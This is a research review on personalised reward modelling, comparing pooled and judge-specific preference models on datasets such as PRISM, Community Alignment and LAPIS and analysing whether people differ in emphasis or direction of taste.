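A test on new judges can still include pairs from the training data. If the training judges split 80–20 on a pair, a model can memorise the majority's choice and predict the same choice for a new judge. It would reach the pooled ceiling on that pair without having learned anything that applies to new pairs.

Holding out individual comparisons isn't always enough to test generalisation. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine replies to each request, which produced 6 to 36 comparisons per request. If a training set contains A over B and B over C from one ranking, those two comparisons already determine the result for A and C. Researchers can avoid this by keeping every comparison for a request on the same side of the split.

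The strictest test uses new judges and new requests together. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used a separate split for each. One had new texts rated by known raters, and the other had new raters but allowed the same texts to appear in training and testing. This overlap could raise every model's score on the new raters, but it matters less for comparing models with and without information about the raters, because both would benefit.

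### Shuffling the judges' identities

Researchers can test more directly whether a model has learned about individuals by shuffling which judge gave which answer. On a pair where Ana picked the short reply and Ben the long one, the researcher assigns the two answers to Ana and Ben at random, and does this separately for each pair. The preference share on every pair stays the same, so a pooled model isn't affected. A judge-specific model trained on the shuffled data can no longer learn that Ana consistently prefers short replies. If it does just as well on the original test answers, its score doesn't depend on persistent differences between judges.

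*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) used this kind of shuffle to study how people explain their labels. It kept each item's explanations fixed and randomly reassigned the writers' names, repeating the shuffle 5,000 times. The differences in style between people were generally small, but they were much more consistent than in the shuffled data.

This method needs several judges for each item, which PRISM doesn't have. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) used a related test that doesn't require judges to see the same pairs. They fitted weights for each judge, then predicted that judge's new answers using either the judge's own weights or those of another judge chosen at random.

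For simulated judges with opposing tastes, a judge's own weights were about 40 percentage points more accurate than another judge's. For real judges, the difference was about zero, both among 1,029 people in PRISM and among 200 people in Community Alignment, a larger dataset collected in five countries. The Community Alignment users had a median of 225 pairs each, so the result isn't simply due to a lack of data per person.

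In Community Alignment, removing the personal part of every judge's weights changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The researchers also adapted the model to 60 new judges using between 5 and 50 answers from each, but this was never more accurate than using the shared weights, and with five answers it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The shared weights improved on the original reward model by 3.0 points for known judges and 2.9 for new ones. The model had therefore learned a taste common to the judges, which also applied to new people.

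The result doesn't prove that people in these datasets lack stable individual tastes. When Eldagla and colleagues added a strong artificial preference to the PRISM data, their method detected it, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They accept that the method could still miss preferences that are weaker or take a different form. The features might also explain the result, because they came from a reward model trained without distinguishing between judges. In simulations by Barreto and colleagues, adapting the weights on features learned that way did no better than the pooled model, but adapting the weights on features learned with the judges' identities did better.

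Cai and colleagues did find a small benefit of 0.7 points on PRISM, using a different method. A shuffle would help show whether this gain came from information about the judges or from a better way of training the shared part of the model.

### When a swap changes more than the judge

Swapping two people's histories can make a model seem more tailored to each person than it is. Suppose Carla's earlier answers are about cooking and Ben's are about law. If the model gets Ben's history when predicting Carla's answer to a cooking question, it loses useful information about cooking as well as about Carla, and its accuracy could fall for either reason.

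Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured this effect in a different task, where a model uses a person's earlier news articles to predict the category of another article. They compared each person's own history with several replacements:

| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person's own | 79.4% |
| Other people's articles, matched for category and similar text | 78.4% |
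| A similar person's | 75.8% |
| A random person's | 69.2% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |

Replacing a person's history with a random one lowered accuracy by about 10 points. But a model given the person's own history was only 2.3 points more accurate than a model trained to work without one. Articles matched by subject gave accuracy within a point of the person's own history, even though they came from several different people. Most of the 10-point drop therefore came from giving the model articles on the wrong subjects.

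The remaining advantage of a person's own history over a similar person's was also smaller for new people, at 0.65 points (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2) compared with 3.2 points for people in the training data. Romanova and colleagues therefore recommend testing on new people, substituting histories with similar content, and comparing against a model trained without histories. The same precautions make sense for preference pairs, although the size of the effect may differ.

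A model can depend on a person's identity without making better predictions as a result. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026) studied short-video recommenders that give each user a personal set of weights. Swapping the weights between users reduced performance by about 1.2 percentage points in some designs, which shows that those systems used the personal weights. But on one dataset, personal weights made recommendations significantly worse for the least active tenth of users in four of six designs, although these users should have benefited most. Testing whether personal weights help requires a comparison with a pooled model.

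### Other populations and demographic information

A developer might hope to predict a new judge's ratings from facts such as age or gender, without first collecting any ratings from that judge. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this on ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment from 2,614 people. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict a person's ratings from the text alone, or from the text and the person's age, gender, race and education. Other versions received an ID number for each person.

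For people in the training data, demographic details improved predictions a little and identification numbers improved them much more. For new people, neither gave a meaningful improvement over the text alone. An unfamiliar number couldn't have helped, but demographic details could have if the model had learned how they relate to ratings. The details helped mainly with people whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, which suggests that the model used them to recognise individuals. The model predicted ratings rather than choices between replies, but the result is still a good reason to test demographic predictions on new people.

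Moving a model to another population is a different test, because both its average predictions and its shared features may stop working. Higashi tried this with two groups who had rated the same artworks: 129 university students in Japan and China, and a larger group from the existing LAPIS dataset. A pooled model trained on the LAPIS group predicted the students' ratings with an average correlation of 0.466, almost as high as the 0.473 from a model trained on other students.

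When adapted to each student using 100 of their ratings, a judge-specific model trained on the LAPIS group reached 0.508, compared with 0.501 for one trained on students. The features learned from one group were therefore useful for the other, and the LAPIS-trained model may have done slightly better because that group had more people.

The benefit of adapting to individuals depended more on who was being predicted than on who had supplied the training data. Adapting raised the correlation by 0.03 to 0.04 for the students, whichever group the model had trained on. For the LAPIS group, it raised the correlation by 0.085 when the model had trained on the students, even with only 50 ratings per person. Culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale could explain why the students differed less from one another, and a comparison of two groups can't separate these causes.

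## How can a model represent judges who differ?

During training, a pooled model combines the judges' conflicting tastes into one score for each reply, and how it combines them determines whose preferences the score reflects.

### What a pooled model learns from mixed judges

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Some of its replies mention the Pell Grant, which is US government aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and slightly prefer replies that leave it out, but the information may decide whether a poorer student can afford college.

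Suppose 60% of users are high-income and 40% are low-income, and we can measure how much they value three replies on a common scale:

| Reply | Value to high-income users | Value to low-income users | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the grant | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 60% |
| Brief mention | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Full explanation | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 40% |

A reply's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the probability that a random judge prefers that reply to a random alternative. For example, judges prefer the brief mention to no mention 40% of the time and to the full explanation 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 50%.

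Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by their Borda counts if the data compare every pair equally often and the model can give each reply any score. Training adjusts each reply's score until its predicted wins match its wins in the data. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the reply with the most wins gets the highest score. In the example, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for no mention, 0 for the brief mention and −0.27 for the full explanation. The model then predicts that the reply with no mention beats the brief mention 57% of the time and the full explanation 63% of the time, which averages 60%, as in the data.

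The pooled model therefore ranks the full explanation last, although its average value is more than three times that of any other reply. A Borda count measures how many alternatives a reply beats for each judge, but not by how much. The full explanation beats both alternatives for a low-income student whether its value to that student is 10 or 1,000. Pukdee and colleagues show that training finds the closest match to how judges' votes divide, but those votes don't separately record how much each judge cares.

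Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the pooled model orders replies by average value if judges' individual departures from the average follow the same distribution for every reply and are independent between replies. The grant example violates the first assumption because users disagree far more about the full explanation than about the brief mention.

Preference accuracy can't reveal the problem, and here it is higher for the Borda ranking. A model that ranks replies by Borda count picks the majority's choice on all three pairs and scores 60%. A model that ranks them by average value picks the minority's choice on both pairs involving the full explanation, so it scores only 47%. Average value isn't necessarily the better target, though. Using it requires a common scale for different people's preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the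 people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Why average reward requires information about judges

If low-income users valued the full explanation at 2 instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but the explanation's average value would fall to 0.8, the lowest of the three. So no method could determine from these choices alone whether the full explanation is the best or the worst reply on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this limit applies to comparison data in general, even in unlimited amounts.

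That proof assumes that judges always pick the reply they value more. If they sometimes pick the other one, how consistently they choose might show how strong their preference is. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) studies this case by dividing judges into types, each of which follows its own Bradley-Terry model. Under such a model, a judge who picks reply A over reply B 90% of the time has a reward gap of 2.2 in favour of A, and one who picks A 60% of the time has a gap of 0.4.

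However, anonymous answers mix the types together. Suppose about 60% of all answers favour A. If every judge picks A 60% of the time, the average gap is 0.4 in favour of A. If two-thirds of judges pick A 90% of the time and the rest pick it only 0.1% of the time, the share of answers for A is still about 60%, but the average gap is 0.8 in favour of B. Shirali and colleagues prove that average reward can't be learned from anonymous comparisons.

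The pooled ranking also depends on which replies the researcher includes. In one example, two equally common types of judge disagree strongly about replies 1 and 2, and a third reply rarely appears. Raising the third reply's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% changes the winner from reply 2 to reply 1, although no judge's preferences have changed. In another example, one type of judge strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one mildly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. They beat either alternative only 50.3% of the time, but training a language model to maximise the score could still make it write medium summaries consistently.

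A small amount of information about the judges helps. If each comparison comes with a second one by the same judge, Shirali and colleagues can approximately correct for the differences between types of judge. With answers from every type on every pair, they can find the language model with the highest average reward without first training a reward model, but their method uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no method that skips the reward model can use the other pairs, and conclude that using all the data requires separate reward models for different judges.

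If average reward is defined so that more consistent choices are treated as stronger preferences, someone who always prefers British spelling might count for more than someone who wavers over a difficult medical question. Knowing who gave each answer makes it possible to estimate this average, but doesn't show that the average measures what matters to people.

### Giving each reply a score and a spread

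A pooled model can represent disagreement by predicting a range of values for each reply. In the version proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, reply A has a mean value μ_A and a spread s_A, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the means are one point apart and both spreads are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both spreads are 2, it wins 64% of the time. A standard Bradley-Terry model can represent the second case only by moving the two scores closer together.

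Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which some judges had compared replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The model wasn't told which instruction applied to each pair. They measured the fraction of the variation in value that came from differences between replies rather than from the spread around each reply's mean. It was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness data, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The spread therefore reflected the conflict between the two instructions.

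They also used the spread to make the model more cautious. They tested models on pairs of replies to jailbreaks (requests designed to trick a language model into harmful answers), one safe and one harmful. A standard pooled model preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. A model that predicted probabilities over a set of possible values did so 32.1% of the time when they ranked replies by average value, but only 13.4% of the time when they used a value near the bottom of each reply's range. Its accuracy on the helpfulness data was 66.2% with either ranking, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Ranking by the low value helped avoid replies that some judges would strongly object to, but this benefit didn't appear in preference accuracy on ordinary pairs.

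Pairwise choices don't determine the size of the spreads, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* fixes the scale by adding two labels for each reply, which record whether its value is above a low bar and above a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2. If a reply has an 84% chance of being above the low bar and a 16% chance of being above the high one, its mean is 1 and its spread is 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, its mean is still 1 but its spread is 2.

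The study reports better results than other pooled models on four datasets where judges disagree, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Existing datasets rarely include such labels, so the researchers generated them with another reward model or a language model. The estimated spread may therefore partly reflect how those models score replies rather than how people disagree.

A spread can't help predict which reply an individual judge will prefer. Ana and Ben disagree about length, so a long reply might get a large spread, but the model still makes the same pick for both. The model also treats the values of the two replies as independent, although anyone who shares Ben's taste will like the long reply and dislike the short one.

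### Learning a new judge's weights from three answers

The model from Barreto and colleagues uses the same features for every judge but gives each judge personal weights, so judges can pick different replies. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting a weighted sum to preference pairs amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two replies' features.

Suppose the features are concision and warmth, and known judges give them average weights of 1 and 0.5. Carla, a new judge, compares three pairs of replies. After each answer, we can adjust her weights with the rule

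new weights = old weights + (1 − P) × (features of her pick − features of the other reply),

where P is the probability that the model gave to her pick before seeing it. An unexpected answer changes the weights a lot, and an expected one changes them little.

| Carla's pick, compared with the other reply | Difference in concision | Difference in warmth | P | Weights afterwards (concision, warmth) |
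|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer and warmer | −1 | +1 | 0.38 | 0.38, 1.12 |
| Longer, equally warm | −1 | 0 | 0.41 | −0.22, 1.12 |
| Warmer, equally long | 0 | +1 | 0.75 | −0.22, 1.37 |

The first answer could mean that Carla likes long replies, warm replies or both, so the rule changes both weights by the same amount. The second answer separates the two preferences, because the replies differ only in length. The third answer mostly confirms what the model already predicted.

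Suppose a new pair has a short, cold reply and a longer, warmer one. The longer reply has a 38% chance of being preferred under the average weights and an 83% chance under Carla's. The evidence about length alone is weak, though. When two replies are equally warm, her weights give the longer one only a 55% chance. If she had picked the shorter reply in the second pair by mistake, her final weight for concision would have been 0.78 instead of −0.22, and the model would have given the shorter of two equally warm replies a 69% chance.

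The example makes one pass through the answers. Standard logistic regression would continue until it found the best fit, but no best fit exists here. Some weights reproduce all three of Carla's choices, and scaling those weights up always raises the probability the model gives to her choices. A developer therefore has to stop early or penalise weights that move too far from the average.

Eldagla and colleagues use such a penalty in their model, which adds a personal adjustment for each judge to the population weights. They compare it with LoRe, a 2025 method that also uses shared features but requires each judge's weights to be positive and add up to 1. On the Community Alignment data, LoRe fitted 99.5% of the training answers but predicted only 61% of new ones, while their model fitted 72.5% and predicted 67%. LoRe had largely memorised its training pairs, a particular risk when every judge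 has separate parameters.

Barreto and colleagues tested their method mainly on constructed judges, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties, such as length and the number of adverbs. Given ten answers from each new judge, their model predicted about 70% of further choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two leading language models in 2024, were given the same ten answers as text and did no better than chance. Real people are unlikely to judge a reply by how many adverbs it contains, so the language models' result may understate what they can infer about ordinary tastes.

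### Inferring a judge from past answers

Variational preference learning (VPL), a method from 2024, trains an encoder, a network that summarises several of a judge's earlier comparisons as a probability distribution over lists of numbers. The reward model takes one of these lists as an additional input when it scores a reply. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together, so the encoder learns to keep whatever helps predict the judge's other choices. When Carla arrives, the encoder produces her list from her answers, so VPL doesn't need to fit new weights for each person. The list is called a latent variable because no one observes it directly or decides what its entries mean.

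On one set of constructed judges, Barreto and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between VPL (61.49%) and their own method (61.61%). They took VPL's figure from its developers and tried to reproduce the same test. Both figures are for known judges, so they don't show how well either method adapts to new judges.

PAL, also from 2024, assumes that a few typical judges can represent a population. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes it as giving each person an ideal point in a shared space, where replies closer to that point get higher scores. PAL finds this point by mixing a fixed number of prototypes. If one prototype represents a taste for short replies and another a taste for long ones, a person in between might be 80% the first and 20% the second. PAL needs enough answers from a new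 judge to estimate these percentages. Because it has few parameters for each person, it should be less prone to memorising their answers, but it can't represent someone whose tastes lie outside the range of the prototypes.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* represents a person with a written description instead of numbers. A language model first guesses which replies the person picked in some of their past comparisons and gives a reason for each guess. The method discards the reasons behind wrong guesses. It repeats this ten times with different random subsets and keeps the set of reasons that best predicts some of the person's other answers. The language model then uses these reasons to write a persona, such as someone who values balanced arguments. Finally, the method selects a few of the person's past choices as examples. An automated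 judge or a reward model can then use the persona and examples when comparing new replies.

People can read and correct a persona, but it may sound more specific to a person than it is. The researchers checked personas against the sentence or two that each PRISM participant had written about what they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged that 56% of the personas written by a 70-billion-parameter model matched the right person's statement. It also judged that 46–47% matched a random person's statement, which means much of each description would have suited someone else.

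*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combines ideas from several of these methods. Its model turns a person's past choices into lists of numbers and replaces each list with the nearest entry in a shared codebook, so people with similar tastes should share some entries. The model then combines a person's entries with the current conversation, because the same taste may lead to different choices when the subject changes.

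| Method | Shared by all judges | Personal to each judge | What a new judge supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled score, with or without a spread | The whole model | Nothing | Nothing |
| Shared features | The features | Weights | Answers (about 30 in simulations) |
| VPL | The encoder and the reward model | A latent variable | A few answers |
| PAL | The prototypes | Percentages of each prototype | A few answers |
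| SynthesizeMe | The language model and its instructions | A written persona and example choices | Often 5 to 15 answers |
| EpiPersona | The codebook and the reward model | A set of codebook entries | Past answers |

### Accuracy on PRISM

PRISM is the main test of these methods on real individuals because it records who gave each answer. It has about 1,500 participants from 75 countries, but most held only five or six conversations. The table compares judge-specific models with pooled ones on new conversations with PRISM participants. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

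| Study and base model | Pooled model | Judge-specific model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe, Llama 3B | 61.66% ± 1.70 | 61.53% ± 1.75 | −0.1 points |
| SynthesizeMe, Llama 8B | 64.29% ± 1.73 | 63.11% ± 1.70 | −1.2 points |
| SynthesizeMe, Llama 70B | 63.50% ± 1.73 | 64.03% ± 1.70 | +0.5 points |
| EpiPersona, Llama 3B | 56.58% ± 1.47 | 60.23% ± 1.76 | +3.7 points |
| EpiPersona, Llama 8B | 57.11% ± 1.55 | 58.54% ± 1.76 | +1.4 points |

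The SynthesizeMe figures compare reward models trained with and without personas. None of the three differences is larger than the uncertainty in either score, even though the researchers chose test pairs that should favour personalisation. They selected requests that a language model rated as suitable for personalisation and pairs on which five automated judges disagreed.

Personas helped more when an automated judge made the predictions without training on PRISM. Adding example choices to the prompt of the 70-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy from 54.35% to 57.76%. This gain is useful for a developer who can't train a reward model, but the accuracy is still almost six points below that of the pooled reward model of the same size.

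VPL and PAL also did worse than the pooled reward model in this study. With the 8-billion-parameter base model, VPL scored 58.23% and PAL 54.23%, compared with 64.29% for the pooled model. But the pooled model had the advantage of more training data. The researchers trained it on all the available data except the answers it had to predict, including data from people and pairs they had filtered out of the benchmark, and possibly earlier answers from the test participants. The gap in scores therefore reflects the extra data as well as the difference between the methods.

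EpiPersona's gain of 3.7 points is the largest in the table, and the intervals for the two models don't overlap. With the larger base model, the gain falls to 1.4 points and the intervals overlap. The pooled models in that study are also unusually weak. On a different split of PRISM, *PEBS* (2026) reports that a pooled 7-billion-parameter model predicted 64.00% of the choices made by 278 people who had supplied no training data. The pooled baseline in *P-GenRM* (2026) scored 63.27% ± 0.62 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

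A harder test seems unlikely to explain EpiPersona's lower scores. The EpiPersona and SynthesizeMe papers report the same results for VPL to two decimal places, including the margins of error, which suggests that both used the same test. If so, SynthesizeMe's pooled models beat EpiPersona by 1.4 points with the smaller base model and 5.8 points with the larger one. EpiPersona's gain over its own pooled model may then largely disappear when a pooled model has more data.

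Other improvements can matter as much as personalisation. *PEBS* found that increasing its pooled model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by about three points. Zhang and colleagues compared their pooled model with the judge-specific method from Cai and colleagues. The judge-specific method scored almost the same with the larger base model (57.14% against 57.11%) and 0.9 points lower with the smaller one.

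Some published results for LoRe are unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues couldn't reproduce its accuracies. They report that LoRe's developers confirmed, in private correspondence, that a data preparation bug had affected those results. In the EpiPersona study, LoRe scored 53.57% with the smaller base model and 51.70% with the larger one, well below the pooled models.

The table therefore gives no clear evidence of a gain of more than about half a point over a well-trained pooled model. This may be partly because each person supplied little data. In SynthesizeMe's version of PRISM, the median participant supplied 22 pairs from five conversations, and several pairs from one conversation may reveal only one or two tastes. But Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights didn't improve accuracy even for the 37 people in Community Alignment with at least 250 pairs each. Removing the penalty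 on personal weights didn't help either, so the penalty hadn't simply suppressed the differences between people.

A person's history may also reflect the subjects they discussed more than their lasting tastes. In a test with automated judges, Zhang and colleagues compared accuracy on new conversations that resembled a person's earlier ones with accuracy on those that didn't. Accuracy on the unfamiliar conversations was 4.3 points lower for EpiPersona and 14 to 18 points lower for two methods that use written personas, including SynthesizeMe. The large drops suggest that those personas are most useful when the subject stays the same. However, preferences in unfamiliar conversations could also be harder to predict in general. Measuring a pooled model's accuracy on the same two groups would help show how much of the drop this explains.

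Tests on constructed judges can show that a method works when people differ in the assumed ways, but they don't settle how much real people differ. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) compares personalised reward models on three benchmarks, all with constructed judges. Two define each judge by the qualities that judge looks for in a reply, and the third builds judges by combining existing reward models. In the constructed population that Eldagla and colleagues used, judges disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. The best single set of weights predicted 52% of new answers, and personal weights predicted 91%. The methods can represent opposing tastes when there is enough evidence of them, but the small gains on PRISM leave open how often real people's tastes are opposed.

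## Do people differ in emphasis or in direction?

Ana and Ben want opposite things from length, but people can also disagree when they value the same qualities. Suppose Ana and Carla both like replies that are correct and warm, but Ana gives correctness a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of 1, while Carla does the reverse. If reply A is one point more correct and reply B is one point warmer, Ana picks A and Carla picks B. They differ only in emphasis, so they pick the same reply whenever one is better on both qualities.

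Ben differs from Ana in direction, so he can prefer one reply to another because it has less of something she likes. A third kind of difference is item-specific taste. Someone might like one reply because it mentions their home town, and their answers about other replies would not have predicted it.

Differences in emphasis and direction both concern qualities that many items have. Shared features can therefore represent the preferences of new judges who differ in either way, but not a judge's liking for one particular item that doesn't depend on such qualities.

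### Two scaling models from the 1970s

Psychologists first wrote down the distinction between emphasis and direction for judgments of similarity. In multidimensional scaling, a researcher asks people how alike various items are, then places the items on a map so that similar ones are close together. Carroll and Chang (1970), in *Analysis of individual differences in multidimensional scaling*, gave everyone the same map but let each person stretch or shrink its axes. A commentary from the Psychometric Society credits the underlying model to Horan in 1969, although it became known as INDSCAL after Carroll and Chang's method for fitting it. With two axes, the distance between items i and j for person k is

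d_k(i, j)² = w_k1 (x_i1 − x_j1)² + w_k2 (x_i2 − x_j2)².

Suppose two faces are 3 points apart in trustworthiness and 4 in dominance. For someone who gives both axes a weight of 1, the distance between them is 5. For someone who gives trustworthiness a weight of 4, it is √(36 + 16), or about 7.2.

The personal weights also determine the direction of the axes. On an ordinary map, a researcher can rotate the axes to any angle without changing the distances, so the choice of axes is arbitrary. *Bayesian Mixed Multidimensional Scaling for Auditory Processing* (2022) explains that weights that apply to every item remove this freedom, because stretching the map along different axes would produce different distances.

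IDIOSCAL, which Carroll and Chang presented in 1972 as a generalisation of INDSCAL, lets each person rotate the axes as well as stretch them. One person might judge faces by a blend of trustworthiness and dominance that nobody else uses. *Hierarchical Multidimensional Scaling for the Comparison of Musical Performance Styles* (2020) points out that both models still assume a common group space, and compares them with a method that doesn't.

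However, similarity data can't reveal a reversed preference, so detecting one requires ratings or choices. The formula squares each difference, so flipping an axis leaves every distance the same. Two people who agree about which faces look dominant will produce the same map, even if one likes dominant faces and the other dislikes them.

### Placing a new person from 10 to 20 judgments

The older models needed a complete set of similarity judgments from each person, and researchers usually compared the models by how well they fitted the judgments of a few dozen people. Higashi rebuilt them to predict the judgments of people who were not in the training data. The study uses ten public datasets with about 20,000 people, roughly half of whom rated jokes. It also analyses ratings of smells and a second group's ratings of the artworks.

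Each item gets eight numbers, which are its positions on eight shared axes. For most of the images, the model computes these positions from the output of CLIP, an existing image model, so it can also place an image that nobody has judged. Each person gets four numbers, which determine how that person uses the axes. For ratings, the prediction is a weighted sum of the item's positions plus a constant, and four versions of the model differ in how far the weights can vary:

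| Version | Weights for one person | Differences it allows |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | The same as everyone's | None |
| D1 | The population's weights, each multiplied by a positive number | Emphasis |
| D2 | Any weights | Emphasis and direction |
| D3 | Any weights, plus an adjustment for each item | Emphasis, direction and item-specific taste |

As in VPL, an encoder computes a new person's four numbers. It converts each of the person's judgments, together with the item's position, into a list of numbers. It then averages the lists, giving more weight to the more informative judgments, so the order of the judgments makes no difference. To train the encoder, Higashi repeatedly split each person's judgments at random, computed the four numbers from one part, and adjusted the whole model to predict the other part. This trained the encoder on small samples and let it use what it had learned about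 how people tend to vary.

Given at least 20 to 50 judgments from a new person, Higashi's encoder did as well as a search for the four numbers that best fitted that person's answers, and with fewer judgments it did better. Higashi first tried an encoder that outputs a probability distribution, as VPL's does, but it gave everyone the same numbers and the model learned to ignore them.

Higashi divided people into ten groups and predicted each group with a model trained on the other nine. The population averages used as the baseline also came only from the training groups. Including the person being predicted in those averages would have raised the baseline's score by about 0.03, as much as some of the gains in the study.

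| Material | Measure | Gain from emphasis (D1 over D0) | Further gain from direction (D2 over D1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces arranged by personality | Rank correlation | +0.039 | +0.002 |
| Face attractiveness, 20 ratings | Correlation | +0.033 | +0.001 |
| Face similarity, 20 triplets | Triplet accuracy | +6.1 points | −0.9 points |
| Artworks, 20 ratings | Correlation | +0.092 | +0.011 |
| Artworks, 100 ratings | Correlation | +0.123 | +0.021 |
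| Photographs (AADB), 100 ratings | Correlation | +0.029 | +0.003 |
| Photographs (EVA), 100 ratings | Correlation | +0.017 | +0.020 |
| Jokes, 50 ratings | Correlation | +0.056 | +0.004 |

### Faces

In the first dataset in the table, 1,682 people arranged faces on a screen so that those with similar personalities were close together. Each person saw 20 of 96 faces, a few at a time. Higashi used 70% of a person's trials to place that person and predicted the distances in the rest. Other people's average arrangement had a rank correlation of 0.295 with the actual distances, and D1 raised it to 0.338. Five trials gave a correlation of 0.325, and 20 were almost as good as 40.

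The gain is small, but the judgments are noisy, with a correlation of only 0.309 between two halves of a person's own trials. A swap test confirmed that the four numbers describe individuals. Among 150 people, a person's own numbers gave a correlation of 0.352, the population average gave 0.302, and another person's numbers did worse than the average, at 0.259. A similar swap on PRISM had made almost no difference.

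In the triplet task, people saw three faces and picked the odd one out, so chance accuracy is 33.3%. With 20 triplets from each new person, D1 raised accuracy from 58.8% to 65.0%. On faces not used in training, it raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.9%.

On a further set of 1,000 triplets, with 24 judges each, D1 used about 130 of a person's earlier judgments to predict 64.2% of that person's answers, while the majority of the other judges predicted 62.5%. A small group's majority tends to understate the pooled ceiling, so the 1.7-point lead is only modest evidence that D1 passed that ceiling.

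Both of these tasks measure similarity, so only the attractiveness ratings can show whether people prefer opposite ends of an axis. Even there, comparing D1 with D2 isn't enough, because D1 can fit a reversed preference using only positive multipliers. If it learns one axis for "figurative" and another for "abstract", it can represent someone who favours abstract art by giving the second axis more weight. LoRe's weights are also positive, so it could do the same.

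Higashi therefore also estimated each person's weights directly from that person's ratings, without the encoder, and compared their direction with the population's. In the London Set, where 2,501 people rated 102 faces, 1.6% had weights that, overall, pointed away from the population's. Forcing everyone's weights to have the same signs as the population's improved predictions, probably because weights estimated from one person's ratings of 82 faces are noisy and the restriction removed some of the noise. The restriction could also have hidden a few real reversals.

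Stronger evidence comes from 60 Chinese judges who each rated 5,500 faces. No judge's weights pointed away from the population's, and forcing the signs to match reduced the correlation by only 0.002. Differences in emphasis seem to describe judgments of faces well, with exceptions. When 1,751 people arranged only White faces, D1 gave no detectable improvement and D2 added 0.018. Higashi ran the analysis on simulated people with equally noisy judgments and could not determine what kind of difference was responsible.

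### Artworks and the 28% on the other side

The artworks come from LAPIS, in which 553 people rated paintings and other works from 0 to 100. Other people's average ratings correlated at 0.435 with a new person's ratings. D1 raised the correlation to 0.523 after 20 ratings and 0.554 after 100, and D2 reached 0.575 after 100. Direction also mattered in the separate check, where forcing people's weights to have the same signs as the population's lowered the correlation by 0.046 on average, and by more than 0.02 for 53% of people.

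Most of the variation in people's weights (64%) lay along a single line, which closely followed their preference for figurative over abstract art. This preference was very stable. When Higashi split the artworks into halves, people's preferences in one half had a correlation of 0.96 with their preferences in the other.

The population favoured figurative works, but only slightly compared with how much people varied: its position on the line was 0.62 standard deviations from zero. In a bell curve centred there, about 27% of people would fall on the other side of zero, close to the 28% that Higashi found. The distribution had one peak, so there is no need to assume that people who love abstract art form a separate group rather than the tail of a continuous spread. In a simulation with such a spread, D2 beat D1 by 0.032. When 10% of the simulated people had the reverse of the population's preferences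 and the rest agreed with the population, the gap was only 0.005.

Someone can weight one quality in the opposite direction from the population and still largely agree with it. Suppose the population gives figurativeness a weight of 0.6 and rich colour a weight of 0.8. Someone with weights of −0.3 and 0.9 disagrees about figurativeness but still has much in common with the population, because 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.8 × 0.9 is positive. Only 9.6% of the LAPIS judges had weights that pointed away from the population's across all the axes together. By a simpler count, 17.0% preferred abstract works.

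The 28% figure also depends a little on which image model describes the artworks. It ranged from 24% to 30% when Higashi replaced CLIP with two other models.

Results for photographs differed between the two datasets. In EVA, the majority fell on the side of the main dimension of taste that favored natural landscapes, while 29% of people fell on the opposite side. Allowing people to differ in direction improved predictions about as much as allowing them to differ in emphasis. In AADB, allowing differences in direction added almost nothing. The number of judges doesn't explain this discrepancy. Shared taste was weakest for jokes, but allowing reversed preferences barely improved predictions there, so low agreement alone doesn't show that people want opposite things.

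### The same artworks with other judges

The tail nearly disappeared among the 129 students in Japan and China from the transfer test, who rated 2,345 of the same artworks. Only 3.1% had weights that pointed away from their population's, and 7.0% preferred abstract works. After 100 ratings, emphasis added 0.028 to the correlation, about a quarter of its gain in LAPIS, and direction added 0.007, about a third of its gain there.

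Having fewer judges or fewer ratings doesn't explain this, because emphasis still added 0.093 when Higashi cut LAPIS down to 129 people with 227 ratings each. The transfer test showed that the training data doesn't explain it either. The students were more alike than the LAPIS judges, who were mostly Europeans recruited through an open call. The students' individual correlations with the average rating had a standard deviation of 0.15, against 0.25 in LAPIS. Whatever the cause of this difference, the 28% describes one group of people rather than art in general.

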